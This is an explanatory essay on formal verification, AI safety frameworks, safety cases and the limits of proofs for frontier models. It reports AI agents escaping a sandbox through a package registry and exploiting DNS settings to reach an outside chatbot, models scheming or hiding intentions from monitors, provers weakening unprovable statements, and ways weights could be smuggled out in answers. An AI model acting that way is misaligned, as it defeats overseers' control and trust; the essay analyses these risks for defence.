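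*Pre-QED* proposes verification harnesses, which model every legal way of using a library. AI agents build these harnesses from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. One rule might be that a program never reads from a file after closing it. The resulting theorems establish much more about the library, but they are harder to prove because each proof must cover every legal sequence of calls as well as every input. The researchers have released their harnesses as open challenges.

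Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal proves more interesting properties than the absence of crashes, but it has a similar limit. The proof covers a compiled harness for sessions and messages between two people, not Signal's whole code library. Kohli and Chaudhuri reported in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) that AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They put the Lean proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million for the whole study.

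This is valuable because a programming error can undermine a sound protocol. However, Signal group chats rely on code that the theorem doesn't cover.

### From finding proofs to writing specifications

In December 2025, Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Keles thinks it now has. Theorem had already reported a 350-fold speed-up over manual work in *lf-lean*, its project to translate statements and proofs from Rocq to Lean with AI.

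The agent in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) writes a complete proof and submits it to a proof checker. If the checker rejects the proof, the agent receives the failing step and the remaining goal, then tries again, up to 30 times. It proved every theorem in one library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. It also proved everything in the core of Iris, an expert-built framework for reasoning about programs that share memory.

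The checker makes this kind of trial and error safe, but it can't reject a wrong specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that once the proof passes, people still have to decide whether the model matches the program and whether the specification expresses what they want.

One of their examples comes from FaithformBench, a set of tests for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. An AI system translated the step into a Lean statement in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. Lean can therefore prove the statement, because an if-then statement is true when its condition is never met.

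The same thing can happen with security software. A theorem that nobody with an expired password can log in is useless if passwords in the model can't expire.

Formal specifications of existing software can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to specify etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but matched little of etcd's code. Specifications that frontier AI models wrote for existing software scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

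Asking another AI to review the specification helps only partly. In a study of specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, AI-written specifications sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. An AI rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken a statement it can't prove.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) show how engineers can check a formal model of software more thoroughly. They had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then had to approve the work. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16% of CPython. The work also produced 418 bug reports,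 about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

Those bugs are useful whether or not anyone finishes the proofs. The evidence that each copy matches the original is still partly statistical. If 30,000 random inputs produce no mismatch, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the two disagree on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 inputs of that kind, but an attacker would look for the inputs where they disagree. A translator proved correct would remove this doubt, which is why Tolmach and Klaus recommend mechanical translation.

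### A proof that missed the attack

Even specifications written by experts can omit important requirements. WPA2, the security standard for most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, begins each connection with a handshake in which a device and a router agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake's messages. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still decrypt some traffic.

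The attacker replays a handshake message, which makes the device reinstall the same key and reset a counter. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with one key, so resetting the counter exposes the data. The theorem remained true because the attacker never learned the key, but nobody had required the device to install each key only once.

Formal methods can also catch such problems early. While engineers were drafting TLS 1.3, the protocol that now protects much of the web's traffic, formal verification helped to find an attack that let someone impersonate a client, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recounts. The difference was which properties the researchers had thought to specify.

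Announcements can make a proof sound broader than it is. In October 2025, Succinct Labs said it was working with another company to verify all the core components of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found that the work had proved strong properties of certain parts of SP1 but had known limitations and some previously unnoticed gaps.

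Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved and everything they had to trust. When only a few experts could produce such proofs, their reputations and years of peer review gave some assurance that the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. Some software, such as a user interface, also has no exact definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula.

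### What verified infrastructure adds to AI safety

RAND, an American research institute, has studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question. RAND is also funding a practical test, which Galois' *High Voltage* describes. The project aims to verify about 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel, the part of the WireGuard networking software in which two computers agree on a key. It would prove that the code follows the protocol and is free of memory errors. At seL4's pace, this would take nearly three person-years, but the project is meant to take far less.

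Proofs like these make it harder for anyone to break in, including an AI. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. If a theorem rules out every memory error in a program, even the most capable attacker has to look for another type of flaw. This is much of why ARIA has turned towards verified software. Ammann (2026) argues that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can verify it.

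Isolation is the most direct benefit for AI safety. A developer could run an untrusted model on a verified kernel that gives it no access to the network, and the theorem would hold whatever the model did. But a verified kernel wouldn't have stopped agents from escaping OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026, because they got out through the package registry, which was allowed to use the internet. The developers would also have needed a proof that the registry passed on only legitimate package requests.

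Verified software could also protect a model's weights from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a verified component lets at most a gigabyte a day leave the data centre, copying the weights out would take almost three years. This limit is easy to state, and the component can measure how much data leaves.

A limit on outgoing data suits a research system better than a public one. A service that sends a billion two-kilobyte responses a day puts out two terabytes, so a limit on the total would have to be too high to protect the weights. The developer could limit each customer instead, but a thief might open many accounts and have the model hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The limit also does nothing about an employee who carries a disk out of the building. A proof that the weights are safe has to assume this won't happen,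 and the chance that the assumption fails adds to whatever risk the theorem allows.

A gatekeeper depends on this kind of software too. Its certificate checker is small, but it runs on an operating system and a processor, and an AI that could tamper with either might get past the checker without a valid certificate.

None of these theorems covers what an agent does with the access it has. A company might let an AI agent pay its suppliers, and engineers could prove that the agent pays only approved suppliers and never more than £10,000 at a time. The agent could still pay an approved supplier for goods that nobody ordered, or divide a large payment into twenty small ones. A daily limit would stop the agent from splitting payments, but the specification would have to define which goods the company needs to stop it from paying for unordered ones.

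Tighter permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but they also reduce its usefulness. An agent that writes software must be able to change code, and one that advises people must be able to send them text. The hackers in the HACMS test couldn't take over the helicopter's flight controls, but anyone who controls a camera can still send the pilot a false picture.

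## What do frontier developers rely on instead, and why?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used AI to prove theorems about other people's software, but no frontier developer has published a proof that one of its own general-purpose models is safe. Methods that give a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour are uncommon and impractical for frontier models. Developers instead combine tests, safety training, isolation and monitoring, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

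Most large developers describe this approach in a published safety policy, and the policies are similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 developers as of 2025, lists capability thresholds in nine of the policies, protection against model weight theft in 11, and safeguards on released models in all 12.

### How the safeguards fit together

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

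If a model's capabilities are below a certain threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe because it isn't able to do serious damage. Tests support this argument only weakly. Although one successful attack is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, it may fail a thousand times only because the testers didn't find the right prompt or tools. Once a model passes the threshold, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to rely on safeguards.

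OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards. As the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, OpenAI uses four layers, so that if one fails, another may prevent or limit the harm:

- **Alignment:** training that makes the model behave as its developers intend.
- **Isolation:** limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
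- **Blocking:** classifiers, which are filters that judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones.
- **Monitoring:** systems and people that look for unusual behaviour and step in.

The company relies on different layers at different stages, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated training and test environments | Isolation and monitoring |
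| Internal use | On employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, partly because the models being studied haven't finished their safety training. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. Before employees start using a model this way, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave.

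An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how the layers work in practice. An agent in training exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

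OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These are improvements, but a large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, together they could take 35,000 actions before the order took effect.

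### How much confidence do developers claim?

Seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. They found that even the newer, fuller safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". They advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

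The institute isn't neutral, since its president is Max Tegmark (Fortune, 2025) and Stuart Russell was one of the seven experts. But the wording of OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* supports this criticism. The framework allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

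Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that another OpenAI document does include numbers, defining a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. These figures set a threshold for severity but no limit on how often such incidents may occur, and the societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs both.

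According to METR, xAI and Magic emphasize quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers do. A benchmark score can be a failure rate, but only on a fixed set of questions. It also offers no protection unless a bad score has consequences. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions and gave the company a failing grade.

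Developers also measure and publish how often models misbehave in particular ways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is impressive, but the rate would have to fall by another factor of a million to reach 1 in 100 million.

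OpenAI's four layers together could have a much lower failure rate than any single layer, but only if they fail independently, which nobody has shown. For example, a model that hides its intentions well might both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors.

The index's experts also question how much developers should rely on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". This objection is strongest for irreversible harm. Detecting the agent's messages to the chatbot after 15 minutes was good enough, but the same delay might be too long for a stolen copy of a model.

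The public mostly has to trust what developers report about themselves, and outside scrutiny can help with this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These groups may find mistakes that OpenAI missed, but they face the same limits on what testing can show.

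### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case could bring all this evidence together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

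*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older methods don't carry over directly. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a precise specification, and its parts behave predictably, so its safety case can include formal proofs. But developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training it. Its behaviour also changes with the prompt and further training, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

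There may also be no correct answer to measure a model against, in which case the developer may argue that the model is no worse than what people already use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice as often as an ordinary web search does. This comparison may be a good reason to allow the chatbot, but it doesn't show that either is safe.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that researchers working on frontier AI safety cases have adopted the name without enough of the method. Traditional safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, follow a system from the start of its development until it goes out of use. The cases that AI researchers have proposed mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and their argument for its safety is that the developer can't find anything wrong with it.

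An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. For a frontier model, those decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or choosing a design whose reasoning is easier to follow. Feakins and colleagues also object that one published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without the argument that should connect them. If a model fails 100 hacking tasks, for example, somebody still has to explain why those tasks represent what a determined attacker could get it to do.

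Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. This is a serious risk when the same company writes the case, judges it and profits from the release. OpenAI's guidelines answer part of the criticism because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing a separate case for each stage, since a decision about training data can affect everything that follows.

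The approach Feakins and colleagues favor would not settle how much risk is acceptable. British safety engineers reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, and suggest that this principle makes the problem more manageable. But if the harm is infinite, no amount of effort to reduce its probability is disproportionate, so someone still has to choose a limit, as Russell does.

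These critics don't recommend proof as the alternative, because they expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. People have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. The machine-written proofs of 2026 have weakened the doubts about software but not those about neural networks.

### Why not use proof?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gave three reasons for doubting that formal verification can make AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to search for inputs that break a program. Hatfield-Dodds was speaking personally, not for an employer, and likes formal verification but wants it to be part of a wider portfolio.

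One reason is the size of the models. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This is consistent with the 2026 verification competition, where the largest network had 138 million weights. Hatfield-Dodds also called proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact "completely irrelevant". That is too strong for a small network like the power-grid controller, whose proof can leave a margin for rounding errors, but it is a fair concern about language models.

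Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model moves the problem rather than solving it, because people have to be convinced that the model matches reality closely enough before they rely on the proof. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each danger would or wouldn't be a problem.

That is probably the better use of an expert's time for a general-purpose chatbot, but not for a system that controls something like a power grid's frequency, where the world model is small enough to check.

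The third argument concerns plans to replace neural networks with ordinary software that AI writes and proves correct. Hatfield-Dodds supports using such software where it works better, but doubts that it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Some tasks would still need learned models, and someone would have to deal with their risks. Nobody has written an explicit program that converses as well as a language model, so Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to do without neural networks in the finished system remains speculative.

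Building AI systems that only answer questions would not be enough either. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent. Anyone could write a program that repeatedly asks such a system which action to take next and carries out its answer. A gatekeeper could still block dangerous actions, but only if the person who wrote the program used one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a more general reason for the company's approach, which is that it learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI releases systems in stages and uses what happens to improve the next one. This is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but it doesn't answer the advocates' main worry, which is a first serious failure that leaves no opportunity to learn.

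### Competition and the law

Even a developer that wanted to wait for a proof would find it hard to do so alone. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said its own pause in training set it back against competitors, even though the pause lasted less than two weeks. Waiting for a proof could take years, because nobody knows how to produce one.

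The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Russell goes further and accuses companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The experts' finding suggests that voluntary promises are weak when they are hard to keep, but it doesn't establish Russell's accusation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

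The law doesn't require a proof either, and developers can comply using tests, safeguards and documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish an annual framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, as Aesop Academy (2026) summarises it. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models that also covers assessing and reducing serious risks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with both, and says some go beyond current legal requirements.

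### The advocates' replies

Advocates of proof can rightly reply that developers' failure to use it doesn't show that it is impossible. Companies with rivals close behind them and no legal duty to prove anything would probably neglect proof even if it were feasible, so their behaviour is weak evidence about its feasibility. The attempts to verify transformers are much better evidence, and so far they have covered only narrow properties.

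Advocates can also point out that proofs are rapidly becoming cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds spoke two years before Anthropic and Theorem's project. Cheaper proofs greatly weaken any objection based on the cost of expert labour, but they don't make a network smaller or a world model more accurate, so Hatfield-Dodds's first two arguments mostly stand.

If proofs become easier to produce, they could still improve the safeguards developers already use. OpenAI tests its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This red-teaming can find holes, but it can't show that there are none. Proofs could help rule out holes in components such as the package registry and the DNS settings, through which agents have escaped.

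The advocates can still reply that governments could change what developers have to show. Fortune reports that Tegmark blames a lack of regulation for letting competition override safety. A former OpenAI safety lead wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

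A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers. None of these proposals requires proof, but a regulator could add a numerical standard, such as requiring that a monitoring system miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 sabotage attempts. By the 3/n rule, a developer could support that figure with about 30,000 staged attempts and no misses, provided the staged attempts resembled real ones.

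Russell's limit would be much harder to enforce because no developer has evidence that could show a model meets it. A regulator that adopted the limit would have to keep frontier models out of use until someone found such evidence, or accept a weaker standard, as aviation regulators did when they certified software whose reliability they couldn't measure.
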